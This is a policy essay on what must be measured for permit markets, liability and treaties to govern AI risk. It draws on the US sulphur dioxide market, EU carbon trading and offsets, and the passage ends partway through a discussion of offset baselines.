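# What must be measured before markets and treaties can govern AI risk

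## What a permit market, a lawsuit and a treaty each need to measure

Governments can use permit markets, liability law and treaties to reduce a harmful activity. In a permit market, a government caps the total amount of something, such as a pollutant, and issues tradeable permits that each allow the holder to emit or use one unit. Under liability law, someone who has suffered a loss can sue whoever caused it. A treaty is a set of promises between states, with no authority above them to enforce it. Governments have used these instruments against acid rain, defective products and nuclear tests, and researchers and lawmakers now propose them for artificial intelligence. Each instrument works only if somebody can measure what it depends on, and that differs between the three.

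The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026) that "we can't regulate what we can't measure". Steinhardt's evidence comes mostly from other fields. American fuel-economy standards became possible once regulators could test each car repeatably on a chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates the resistance of a road. Oil and gas operators leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then wrote satellite checks into its standards for fuel imports. The EU's AI Act already requires leading developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols, but reproducible test suites are lacking, so developers largely choose how to measure their own systems.

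Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, endorsed Steinhardt's essay and called measurement "a basic prerequisite" for most forms of AI governance. Both writers have a stake in the answer, since Steinhardt works at Transluce, which builds evaluation tools, and Clark has built measurement teams at the AI company Anthropic. The essay's examples are also all successes, and such a list would leave out a government that regulated tolerably well without a good measure.

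Clark had made a more careful case five years earlier in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). The paper defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly over time. It pointed to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM changed its system in response, and a US standards agency went on to test more than a hundred others. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They predicted that otherwise companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with, industry would fund measurement schemes to suit itself, and surprised policymakers would pass hurried, uninformed laws. Their argument implies that governments without measurements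 would still regulate, but badly, which is a much weaker claim than Steinhardt's slogan.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A direct measure counts the harm itself, such as deaths or money lost. A proxy is a quantity used in place of the harm because it is easier to count. Salzman and Ruhl (2001) observed in *Apples for Oranges* that environmental law relies almost entirely on proxies. People care about what acid rain does to the environment and to them, but regulators count tons of sulphur at the power station and assume that the damage rises and falls with the tonnage.

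A unit is the amount that counts as one, and a scheme that looks orderly on paper can fail if its unit is poorly chosen. American developers who destroy a wetland may compensate by restoring another one elsewhere. Most of these trades use the acre as their unit, which Salzman and Ruhl compare to swapping marbles by number and colour when some of the marbles are radioactive. An acre that cleaned the water and held back floods for many people can be replaced by one that does so for hardly anyone.

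A baseline is the level against which a reading counts as high or low, such as last year's emissions or what would have happened without the rule. Lists of AI accidents lack one. The OECD runs a monitor that catalogues thousands of harms from AI, and Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a basic measurement problem threatens new laws on reporting such events. A thousand accidents would be alarming in a million uses but might not be in ten billion, so a count of accidents is hard to interpret without the number of uses.

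Attribution means establishing which actor or system caused a measured harm or emission. Routine genetic sequencing of bacteria, for example, made it possible for food inspectors to trace an outbreak to its source. Measurement error is the gap between a reading and the true value. Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but bias does not, and the regulated party can introduce it deliberately. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance during the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) presents this case as a warning for AI.

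Declarations therefore need verification, which means that someone other than the reporting party checks that they are true and complete. Verification does not always require an instrument at the point of emission. Sigman (2012), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy*, noted that carbon dioxide emissions from most large plants can be calculated cheaply and accurately from the fuel and the production technology.

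A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, especially of tasks that could enable serious harm. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Compute is a proxy in the same sense as tons of sulphur, but the causal chain from compute to harm is longer and much less certain. Steinhardt concedes that AI has no measure as obvious as carbon dioxide, which was natural to track because scientists understood how it led to warming.

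### What each instrument needs

| Instrument | What someone must establish | Who has to accept the finding | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit market | A quantity in interchangeable units, for every participant, period after period | The regulator, and the traders who pay for permits | What it costs each firm to cut back |
| Lawsuit | That the defendant caused the harm, and how large the loss was | A court | The total harm across society |
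| Treaty | Whether another party has broken its promise | A distrustful rival | The exact quantity, so long as a serious breach would show |

The last column explains much of the appeal of permit markets. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, gives the example of two plants, High and Low, that each emit 100 units of carbon dioxide. The government wants to halve the total but does not know that Low can cut emissions far more cheaply than High, so it gives each plant 50 permits. Low then sells permits to High as long as both gain, and they might end with Low emitting 25 units and High 75. Total emissions fall to 100, as planned, at the lowest cost, and the government does not need to learn anything about either plant's finances.

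It still had to count emissions at both plants, and a unit from High had to do the same damage as a unit from Low. Carbon dioxide meets the second requirement because it mixes evenly through the atmosphere. Many pollutants don't mix evenly, so trade can concentrate them in one neighbourhood. Weisbach adds that trading needs firms whose costs differ widely, enough buyers and sellers, and few moral objections to the market itself. There are hundreds of environmental trading schemes but very few in other areas of law. Weisbach attributes this partly to difficulty of measurement, along with lower stakes and inertia.

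A court doesn't need interchangeable units, because it considers one injury at a time and hears evidence on the losses it caused. It does need to attribute the injury to a defendant, and proving causation is often the hard part of a case. A treaty partner may need only a yes-or-no answer, but must get it from a state that may be hiding the truth. A domestic regulator can enter a factory and punish a false report. A foreign government can do neither, so data that would satisfy the regulator may be of little use to it.

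### How likely detection has to be

A permit market needs measurement because firms can cheat, and Sigman sets out how likely detection must be to make cheating unprofitable. In the model, the firm cares only about its average costs. It emits *e* units and hands in permits for *q* of them, so its violation is *e − q*. Each permit costs *p*. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the regulator finds the violation. If the regulator finds it, the firm pays a fine *f* for every missing permit and must also surrender the missing permits, which costs another *p* apiece.

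Consider the firm's choice about a single permit. Buying it costs *p* for certain. Going without costs nothing if the regulator misses the gap and *f + p* if the regulator finds it, which averages out at *d × (f + p)*. So the firm buys the permit when

*p < d × (f + p)*, or equivalently *d > p / (f + p)*.

Sigman derives the same condition by calculus. The firm chooses *e* and *q* to minimise the total of its cost of cutting emissions, its spending on permits and its expected penalty, and its violation cannot fall below zero. With a constant *d* and a flat fine, the best choice of *q* satisfies *p + λ = d × (f + p)*. The term *λ*, the shadow value of the floor on violations, is zero for a firm that cheats and positive for one that strictly prefers to comply.

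A hypothetical smelter emits 1,000 tonnes but holds only 900 permits. Permits cost €50 each and the fine is €150 per missing permit, so the threshold is 50/200, or 25 percent. Buying the 100 missing permits would cost €5,000. If the regulator finds such a gap 20 percent of the time, cheating costs 0.2 × 100 × €200 = €4,000 on average, so the smelter cheats. At 30 percent, cheating costs €6,000 on average, so the smelter buys the permits.

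If the government tightens the cap and the permit price triples to €150, the threshold rises to 150/300, or 50 percent, and last year's standard of inspection is no longer good enough. A stricter cap therefore needs better measurement or higher fines. Measurement error also affects *d*. If the smelter's meter can be wrong by 15 percent in either direction, a shortfall of 100 tonnes in 1,000 looks like an honest misreading, and sending more inspectors to read the same meter will not help much.

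With no fine, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 100 percent, because cheats who are caught only have to buy the permit late. A fine of nineteen times the permit price would lower that threshold to 5 percent. Enormous fines could therefore make up for poor measurement in theory, but Sigman notes that firms can pay only as much as they own, politicians balk at such fines, and violators facing ruin spend heavily on lawyers. Between rival states, nobody collects fines, and the penalty is whatever the other parties do once they find out. A treaty therefore depends more on detection.

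In the first period of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, the fine was €40 per missing permit and the average permit price was €18. At that price, the regulator had to catch at least 31 percent of violations to make cheating unprofitable. At the peak price of €30, the threshold was 43 percent. In the American sulphur dioxide market in 2008, it was only 10 percent, because the fine was $3,337 and the average price was about $380.

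European firms nevertheless seem to have complied almost completely. This puzzled Sigman, who doubted that they expected regulators to catch small violations anywhere near a third of the time. Many violations may have gone unnoticed, but Sigman thinks it more likely that firms feared consequences beyond the fine, such as a damaged reputation or a smaller share of free permits in the next round. The compliance figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they count only the violations that somebody found. Detection also depends on people as well as instruments. Whistle-blowers, often employees, reveal a high share of the serious environmental violations that come to light.

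### When the regulator cannot see emissions

If the regulator cannot raise *d* far enough at a bearable cost, it can turn to the older alternative, which economists call command-and-control. The government orders a reduction and prescribes the means, typically a device such as a scrubber, which cleans the smoke in a chimney. Economists tend to dislike this approach because every firm must fit the device, whether that costs ten million dollars or a hundred million. Grossman and Cole (1999), in *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, reply that this objection leaves out the cost of monitoring.

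To halve emissions with permits, they point out, a government must measure what every source emits now, halve the total, divide the remainder among the firms and then keep monitoring every source. It cannot do the first or last step without measuring individual sources. Under a device rule, it only needs to check that each scrubber is installed and running. It will not know exactly how much pollution the rule prevents, but it can be confident that the rule prevents some. Permits are therefore the efficient choice where cutting pollution is expensive and monitoring is cheap, while a device rule may be where the reverse is true. Better instruments can shift the choice toward permits by making monitoring cheaper.

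Grossman and Cole read the history of American air pollution law this way. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, the country had 86 monitors for sulphur dioxide and one for ozone, and measurement at individual smokestacks was even worse. Half of the state agencies had budgets for fewer than ten staff. Congress chose device rules, and adopted large-scale sulphur dioxide trading only in 1990, after continuous monitors had become affordable.

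The timing fits this explanation better than the evidence of what Congress was thinking. Members did worry about monitoring in 1970, but in more than 1,500 pages of legislative history Grossman and Cole found a single reference to pollution taxes and no sign that Congress considered tradeable permits. Congress can hardly have rejected a permit market for lack of monitors if the idea never came up. By 1977 the number of air monitors had grown more than sixfold and members knew more about the alternatives, yet Congress kept the device rules. Grossman and Cole answer that cheap monitoring of individual sources was still unavailable and that switching systems is itself costly. They make a stronger case that a permit market would have worked poorly in 1970, when it would have had almost no reliable emissions measurements, than that this was why Congress chose device rules.

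Grossman and Cole treat poor measurement mainly as an expense. *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero, 2005) identifies a worse problem, which is that permit trading can itself increase pollution. The paper was prompted by a market in Santiago, Chile, that covered dust from about 600 boilers, ovens and similar sources. The regulator could inspect each source's size, fuel and equipment but could not observe how many hours it ran, so it multiplied the source's emission rate by its maximum possible output and required permits for that amount. Firms were therefore trading permits for potential emissions, a proxy for actual emissions, which are themselves a proxy for harm.

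An invented example with two boilers shows how this goes wrong. Each could emit 100 tonnes a year at full use, but one runs 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so they really emit 90 and 10. If the regulator orders both to fit equipment that halves their emission rate, real emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 50. The regulator could instead give each boiler 50 permits. If the less-used boiler is cheap to clean and the busy one is expensive, the less-used boiler's owner will eliminate its emissions and sell all 50 permits to the busy boiler's owner, whose boiler will still emit 90 tonnes. Because the regulator counts emissions at full use, it records a cut from 200 tonnes to 100 under both policies.

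In the general model, a firm emits *(1 − x) × q*, where *q* is its output and *x* is the share of pollution its equipment removes. The regulator sees only *x*. Montero proves that the best permit scheme never costs firms more than the best uniform standard, but that it can lead to higher emissions, sometimes by enough to make the standard better overall. That can happen only if the firms with the largest output tend to have the highest cleanup costs, as with the boilers, or if cleaning up leads a firm to produce less, so that production shifts toward dirtier competitors. Neither condition guarantees that the standard is better. Permits tend to do better when firms' costs differ more, because trading then saves more.

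The result is not a general argument against markets with poor measurement. Montero also examined a hybrid in which firms trade permits but must all meet a minimum standard. In many cases the best hybrid was permits alone, and it was almost never the standard alone. But the paper does show that capping a proxy does not necessarily cap the thing behind it. This also applies to a market in compute permits, which would trade a proxy too. How well such a market limited harm would depend heavily on whether the buyers were the developers able to do the most damage with each FLOP.

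### The case for acting without a measure

The device rules are also the best evidence for the rival view that governments can act without measuring harm. Hagevik, writing in 1969 and quoted by Grossman and Cole, thought direct regulation had the advantage that a government can "take interim steps even though it has almost no idea of relevant measurements". Those steps seem to have been worthwhile. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the net benefits of the Clean Air Act between 1970 and 1990 at $4.3 trillion to $28.2 trillion. The agency was judging its own programme, which is a reason for some suspicion, but even the low estimate is far above zero. Nobody produced the estimate until the 1990s, so Congress had regulated for two decades without knowing how much harm it was preventing.

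Gasser and colleagues distrust measures for a different reason: they become less reliable with use. Once people know how a regulator will judge them, they optimize for the score, an effect the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse because developers use test results to build models, and a model can adapt to a test even if no engineer directs it to. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that material from several standard tests had accidentally entered the training data. Gasser and colleagues want the law to specify procedures instead of target numbers, setting out who takes part in a decision, what counts as evidence of harm, and when a test expires unless someone revalidates it.

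Their proposal still depends partly on measurement. They want a standing body to review whether each test still tracks the risk it was meant to track, and that body would need some other measure of the risk to do so. Device rules also depend on measurement. An inspector who confirms that a scrubber is running has measured something, though not the harm or even the pollution. Steinhardt's slogan is therefore literally true, because every rule needs some fact that an outsider can check. People still disagree about whether a fact as modest as a running scrubber is enough.

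The rival view holds for smoke because engineers knew what a scrubber does. It is weaker where nobody knows which device or procedure would prevent the harm, and many AI risks have no agreed equivalent of the scrubber. Governments have acted on sulphur, carbon offsets, nuclear tests and biological weapons with measurements that ranged from excellent to almost none. If measurement is a precondition, the efforts with the worst measurements should have failed.

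## Sulphur dioxide trading and continuous monitoring in the United States

The American market in sulphur dioxide had the best measurements of these cases. Congress created it in 1990, as the Acid Rain Program, to cut power plants' emissions to about half their 1980 level, with a long-run cap of 8.95 million tons a year. The programme covered the 110 dirtiest coal plants from 1995 and nearly every fossil-fuel generator above 25 megawatts from 2000.

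### From the chimney to the allowance account

The tradeable permits in this market are called allowances, and each one lets its holder emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. Existing plants receive allowances free each year, in proportion to the fuel they burned between 1985 and 1987. Plants can use their allowances, sell them or bank them for a later year.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme, and its *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains how to count tons. Part 75, the monitoring regulation, dates from 1993 and requires every coal-fired unit to have a continuous emission monitoring system, a set of instruments that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas and the volume of gas flowing past. Multiplying the two gives the amount emitted. For example, if a unit sends 60 million cubic feet of gas up its chimney in an hour, and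 500 parts per million of that gas is sulphur dioxide, it has emitted 30,000 cubic feet of sulphur dioxide. That weighs about 5,000 pounds, or 2.5 tons, so the unit uses 2.5 allowances in that hour.

The plant must record an emissions figure for every hour the unit runs, including start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions. Units that burn oil or gas may instead calculate their emissions from a fuel meter and samples of the fuel's sulphur content. Every quarter, the plant sends its hourly data to EPA in a standard electronic format, and EPA's software checks each hour's calculations. After each year ends, EPA compares each unit's total tons with the allowances in its account. An owner with too few allowances pays a fixed fine for each excess ton and surrenders future allowances to cover the shortfall. Congress set the fine at $2,000 in 1990 and tied it to inflation. By 2025 it had reached about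 $5,053, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

Not all of this equipment was ready when Congress passed the law. Few plants had used flow monitors before 1993, and EPA did not know whether they could meet its proposed 10 percent accuracy standard. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, a 2006 paper by three EPA officials, Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, reports that field tests showed 15 percent was achievable at once, so EPA required that until the end of 1999 and 10 percent afterwards. Many who commented on the draft rule believed that the 10 percent standard could not be met, but the average error in 2000 was 3.3 percent. Grossman and Cole may be right that the market could not have started without affordable gas monitors, but the market itself helped produce good flow monitors.

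### Making honest readings pay

A plant can save money by understating its emissions, and it has the opportunity to do so because it runs its own monitors and pays the people who test them. If a unit emits 20,000 tons a year and its monitor reads 5 percent low, 1,000 tons go unreported, which would save the owner $300,000 a year at the 2004 allowance price of about $300 a ton. Burtraw and Swift (1996), reviewing the programme's first year in *A New Standard of Performance*, reported that it employed fewer than 100 people across the federal and state governments. EPA could not post an inspector at every chimney, so the rules had to make poor measurement cost the plant money.

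The main check on a monitor is the relative accuracy test. A testing team measures the chimney gas with an independent reference method while the plant's monitor is running, and compares the two sets of readings. The score is the average gap between them plus a margin for scatter, as a percentage of the reference reading, so lower is better. A monitor passes if it scores 10 percent or lower. At 7.5 percent or lower, the plant must repeat the test only once a year instead of twice, which saves the plant money. Schakenbach and colleagues reported that scores averaged 2.5 percent or lower.

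A small error can still be worth a lot if it is always in the same direction. The testers therefore also apply a one-tailed statistical test, which detects only readings that are too low. If a monitor averages 480 parts per million where the reference method finds 500, and the gap is too consistent to be chance, the plant must multiply its readings by 500/480, or about 1.04, until a later test shows that the problem has gone. If the monitor reads 20 parts too high, the plant gets no correction and uses up more allowances than it should. The owner therefore has a reason to fix the monitor whether it reads too low or too high.

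The rules also address a cruder form of cheating, which is to let the monitor fail when its readings would be unfavourable. The plant must report a substitute value for every missing hour, and this value rises as the monitor's availability falls. Availability is the share of operating hours for which the monitor has produced valid data. The current rule, in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, has four steps based on availability.

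| Monitor availability | Short gap in the data | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the readings just before and just after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
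| 80 to 90 percent | The highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80 percent | The highest concentration the unit could potentially produce | The same |

The hypothetical unit above normally emits 2.5 tons an hour at 500 parts per million. If its maximum potential concentration is 2,500 parts per million and its monitor's availability falls below 80 percent, it must report 12.5 tons for each missing hour. At an allowance price of $300 a ton, the ten extra tons cost $3,000 an hour. The rule is milder when a well-kept monitor breaks down for an afternoon, because the plant can fill the gap with an average. Plants with scrubbers may also report lower substitute values if they can show that the scrubber was working properly at the time.

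A plant that misses a required test must report substitute values in place of its measurements, even if its monitor is working. When travel restrictions kept testers away from plants in April 2020, EPA had to issue a temporary rule so that operators could keep reporting what their monitors measured.

Under these rules, a gap in monitoring counts against the plant, which gives the plant an interest in closing it. In most regulation, the polluter gains from such gaps because emissions the inspector cannot see count as zero. The same idea applies to small sources, for which precise monitoring would cost more than it was worth. Oil and gas units that emit no more than about 25 tons of sulphur dioxide a year can skip the monitors if they accept emission rates that EPA has deliberately set high.

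A plant determined to cheat could still under-report some of its emissions. Plants must tell EPA and state agencies when a test is due so that officials can come and watch, which means the plant knows the date, much as Volkswagen's software detected when a car was on the test bench. EPA has ways to catch a monitor that is accurate only on test day. It uses software to find units whose fuel use does not match their electricity output, and sends field auditors to those units and to others chosen at random. It also publishes the data so that outsiders can check it. A company representative must certify each report, under penalty of a fine or imprisonment. But a bias of 1 or 2 percent could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation of a test, and for a unit that emits 20,000 tons a year, that is 200 to 400 tons.

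### Compliance and what it cost

Schakenbach and colleagues put overall compliance at more than 99 percent. In 2004, the owners of four units, out of 3,391 in the programme, emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered. The fine that year was $2,963 a ton, so they paid about $1.4 million, when buying the allowances would have cost $139,500. They also had to make up the 465 tons the following year. Over the programme's first ten years, EPA imposed only 21 such penalties, according to figures that Sigman cites.

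Sigman's compliance condition helps explain the record. The fine was so much larger than the allowance price that in 2008 a detection probability of about 10 percent was enough to deter cheating. At that year's peak price of $550, the threshold was still only 14 percent. For a plant that reports its emissions honestly but fails to buy enough allowances, the probability of detection is close to 100 percent, because EPA compares emissions with allowances for every unit. No firm that understood the rules would choose to fall short, so the few that did had probably miscounted or misunderstood. This fits the officials' impression that most problems came from confusion about the rules.

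The 10 percent threshold is the relevant one for a plant that falsifies its readings, and nobody knows the true probability. The compliance rate does not help because it compares allowances with *reported* tons, so a plant whose monitor reads slightly low would count as fully compliant. The accuracy tests are better evidence, and they suggest any hidden emissions were small relative to the total. The officials who reported these results were describing their own programme, but they had published the data for others to check.

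Firms paid for most of this measurement. Sigman cites an estimate by the economist Denny Ellerman and colleagues that monitoring made up about 7 percent of compliance costs. Sigman thinks that large plants could probably have calculated their emissions fairly precisely without monitors. The EPA officials disagree about coal, because its composition varies and many methods of measuring how much a plant burns are inaccurate. Ellerman and colleagues also thought the monitors helped persuade sceptics that trading would cut pollution, so part of the spending on monitoring may have paid for political trust.

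In 1995, the programme's first year, participating plants emitted 5.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide when they were allowed 8.7 million, according to Burtraw and Swift. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that power plants' emissions had fallen to 852,000 tons by 2022, 93 percent below 1995. Trading caused only part of the decline. Railways had been making low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to ship, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. EPA also moved to much stricter rules after 2003. Monitoring measured how far emissions fell, but it could not separate the effects of trading, cheaper coal and stricter rules.

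### Where the damage fell

Congress designed the programme mainly to protect lakes, forests and soils from acid. Later research showed that most of the damage economists can price comes from the earlier deaths of people who breathe the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms in the air. A ton therefore does more harm upwind of a city than upwind of empty land, but an allowance covers one ton emitted anywhere in the 48 contiguous states.

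Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated how much money the programme saved and how trading changed where the damage occurred. They studied 2002, when the programme covered all large plants but EPA had not yet announced the stricter rules.

To estimate the savings from trading, Chan and colleagues modelled 761 older coal-fired units. Each unit could buy coal from one of eight regions or split its purchases between two, and could either fit a scrubber or not, which made 72 options. They used the plants' real choices to estimate how managers weighed the price of coal, scrubbers, boiler alterations and allowances. They then simulated what the same units would have done under a uniform standard, which set one maximum emission rate for every unit and produced the same total emissions. The uniform standard would have cost about $200 million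 more than trading in 2002 (in 1995 dollars, like the other sums from this study), or about a fifth of what the units spent on compliance.

Earlier studies had predicted savings of $784 million to $1.92 billion a year. Chan and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound, partly because plants were still using banked allowances in 2002, which made the effective limit looser than the long-run cap and reduced the gains from trading. However, plants in their model cannot respond to the uniform standard by generating less electricity, which probably overstates the cost of the standard and therefore the savings from trading.

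To find the health damage, they used a model that links a ton of sulphur dioxide from each plant to the change in fine particles in each county. They combined this with the county's population and a published estimate of how particles affect death rates, and valued each death at $6 million in 2000 dollars. They ran the model once with the actual emissions of every unit in the programme, and again for a world without trading, in which each unit emitted only what it could cover with its own allowances for 2002 and any it had drawn from its own bank. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases.

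The damage came to $119.9 billion with trading and $117.8 billion without it, so trading added about $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent, and 386 deaths in a single year. Sellers tended to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and buyers in the Midwest and East. The estimated increase falls to $750 million if each death is valued at $2 million and rises to $3.4 billion with a different study of how particles affect mortality, but trading increased the damage in every version.

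Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the $2.1 billion with the $200 million to conclude that the market did more harm than good. The first figure covers every unit and compares trading with no trading, while the second covers 761 units and compares trading with a uniform standard. On the second comparison, health damage was $170 million lower under the programme. This does not show that trading did no harm, because the simulated standard allowed the 761 units the same 7 million tons or so that they emitted under trading. Their allocations were only 5 million tons, and they covered two-thirds of the excess with allowances from other plants. The comparison therefore leaves out the effect of bringing those allowances east.

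Most low-sulphur coal comes from the West and is expensive to ship, so eastern plants found it costly to cut emissions and bought allowances instead. These plants also had the most people downwind. Montero's model showed a similar risk from firms whose cleanup costs and output are both high, although the regulator in that model could not see emissions, whereas the US regulator could see them very well.

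In 1996, Burtraw and Swift thought it unlikely that trading would concentrate pollution in the wrong places. They were mostly concerned with acid-sensitive areas such as the Adirondack Mountains, and Midwestern utilities had been net sellers of allowances in the first year, though they cautioned that one year of trading was little to go on. They also argued that cutting total emissions by about half would outweigh any local increase. That still seems right for the programme as a whole, since an extra 1.8 percent of damage is small beside the effect of a cap that removes millions of tons.

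The market price did not indicate the scale of the harm either. Dividing the damage by the tons gives an average of nearly $12,000 of harm per ton in 2002, when an allowance cost between $150 and $200. The price reflected the cost of removing a ton under the cap, regardless of how much harm the pollution caused.

Chan and colleagues suggest trading ratios as a remedy. If a ton near Pittsburgh does three times the harm of a ton in Wyoming, the Pittsburgh plant should need three Wyoming allowances to emit it. Much of the uncertainty about the value of a life would cancel out of such a ratio, but uncertainty in the rest of the damage model would not. An owner who doubts a gas reading can ask for a second measurement at the chimney, but no instrument can measure how much harm a ton does downwind, so EPA would have to defend its treatment of wind, chemistry and population to every owner whose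 allowances it marked down.

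## Carbon trading, offsets and estimated reductions

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. A plant must hand in a permit for every tonne it emits, as in the American sulphur dioxide market. But most European plants calculate their emissions from the fuel and raw materials they use, and few measure the gas in their chimneys.

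### Counting carbon from fuel

Carbon that enters a furnace has almost nowhere to go except up the chimney as carbon dioxide, so a plant can work out its emissions from what it burns:

*emissions = tonnes of fuel × energy per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of energy*

Suppose a power station burns 100,000 tonnes of coal in a year. Each tonne holds 25 gigajoules of energy, and this kind of coal gives off about 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. The station has emitted about 100,000 × 25 × 0.0946, or 236,500, tonnes of carbon dioxide, less a small correction for carbon left unburnt in the ash.

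Sigman calls this the mass-balance approach. It works less well for sulphur, because a scrubber can remove most of the sulphur after the coal has burned, whereas very few plants capture their carbon. Fuel use can also be checked against other records, so a station that claimed to have burned only 90,000 tonnes would have to explain its supplier's invoices and the amount of electricity it sold. The estimate is still only as accurate as the weighing and sampling of the fuel, and a 2 percent error in the weight of the coal becomes a 2 percent error in emissions. American law requires large coal plants to measure carbon dioxide in the chimney.

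A national authority approves each plant's monitoring plan in advance. Each year, the operator must have an accredited verifier check its report, submit the report by 31 March and surrender its permits by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The operator hires and pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient.

Monitoring, reporting and verification cost little. A survey of Irish firms in the first trading period, which Sigman cites, put their average cost at €0.04 per tonne, or about €25,000 a year for each firm. A permit for one tonne cost €18 on average. The cost per tonne is low because large plants spread it over so many tonnes, and it is higher at small plants. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) counts 8,704 installations in the system in 2024, of which 4,872 emitted less than 25,000 tonnes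 each. These small sites are more than half of the installations but account for at most 12 percent of the 1,033 million tonnes that the system covered. Countries may exempt such sites if they control the emissions in another way, and the 621 sites they had exempted emitted 0.3 percent as much as the rest.

### Whether plants reported honestly

If the official fine had been the only penalty, full compliance in the first period would have required a 31 percent chance of detection at the average permit price and a 43 percent chance at the peak price. The real chance was probably lower, and firms may have complied because they feared for their reputations too. Official records suggest high compliance after early problems in Germany. Sigman reports that of 1,665 German facilities, 174 committed a violation in 2005 but only 20 did in 2007. Britain detected no violations from 2006 to 2008.

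The fine rose to €100 per missing tonne in 2008, which lowered the threshold to about 15 percent at that period's average permit price of €17. Permits have since become much more expensive. At €75, the price that the European Commission (2025) assumes in its financial estimates, a €100 fine would put the threshold back at 43 percent. The fine now rises with inflation, so the actual threshold would be somewhat lower.

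In 2024, authorities fined 31 installations for emitting more than their permits covered. As in the American market, these fines cover only installations that held too few permits for the emissions they *reported*. To find false reports, authorities have to examine them more closely, and the European Commission's figures show that countries differ widely in how often they do so. The Netherlands and Poland analysed every report in detail, Germany 27 percent and Sweden 5 percent. Authorities across the system rejected 37 reports that a verifier had approved, 30 of them in France. The Netherlands rejected none, but the figures don't show whether Dutch plants report better or French officials apply a stricter standard.

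### Permits without a baseline

Governments made the worst early mistake in the ETS when they used unverified estimates of plants' emissions to decide how many permits to issue for 2005 to 2007. No one had filed an emissions report yet. Many of the estimates came from the companies that would receive the permits free, and a company could expect more permits if it estimated high.

In late April 2006, several governments released their plants' verified emissions for 2005. Emissions were lower than traders had expected, and the price of a permit fell from about €30 to roughly half that within days. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3 percent below the number of permits. Even a surplus that small could drive the price down sharply because firms could not save first-period permits for use after 2007. Once traders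 realised that permits would be left over at the end of the period, an extra one was worth almost nothing, and by late 2007 the price was close to zero.

A surplus of permits may mean that governments issued too many, or that firms facing a price of €20 or €30 cut their emissions. To tell these apart, Ellerman and Buchner had to estimate what the plants would have emitted without the system. They concluded that both had happened, but they could not say precisely how much of each because they had no verified figures from before 2005. Compute permits modelled on carbon trading would face the same difficulty in their first year.

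The episode shows the value of good measurement as well as the risk of going without it. The verified reports exposed the mistake after a single year, and the EU used them to set a tighter cap for 2008 to 2012. But the reports could not prevent the next surplus, which arose when the financial crisis cut industrial output. The EU eventually built a reserve that withdraws surplus permits and cancels some of them. The reserve has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, almost three years' worth of current emissions, according to *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Under a provisional deal of October 2026, it will be able to hold 700 million permits before cancellation begins, up from 400 million.

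Emissions from the sectors covered by the EU carbon market are now about half their 2005 level, and they fell by another 1.3 percent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. The carbon price caused only part of this decline. The European Commission attributes the 10.7 percent drop in emissions from electricity and heat in 2024 largely to growth in renewable and nuclear power, some of which governments subsidised separately.

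A second European market, for buildings and road transport, is due to start in 2028. Nobody could meter every boiler and car, so the companies that supply the fuel will need the permits. This again relies on nearly all the carbon in a fuel ending up in the air.

### Credits for what did not happen

An offset is a credit for an emissions reduction outside the cap. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a wind farm in China could earn credits for the coal power it displaced. A European plant could then surrender those credits in place of permits.

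A plant needs permits for what it emits, while an offset project earns credits for the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been without the project. Additionality is the condition that a credited reduction would not have happened without the credit. If a wind farm would have made enough money from selling electricity, its owner would have built it anyway, and its credits represent no reduction.

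Let *A* be a project's actual emissions, *B* the baseline its owner claims, and *T* the true baseline, which is what the project would have emitted without credits. The owner receives *B − A* credits, but the real reduction is *T − A*, so the owner receives *B − T* too many. Instruments at the site cannot detect this excess, because *T* describes a scenario that did not happen.

An invented factory that would emit 100,000 tonnes a year without credits shows how quickly the error grows:

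| Case | Claimed baseline | Actual emissions | Credits | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline, small improvement | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Baseline 10 percent too high, same improvement | 110,000 | 95,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
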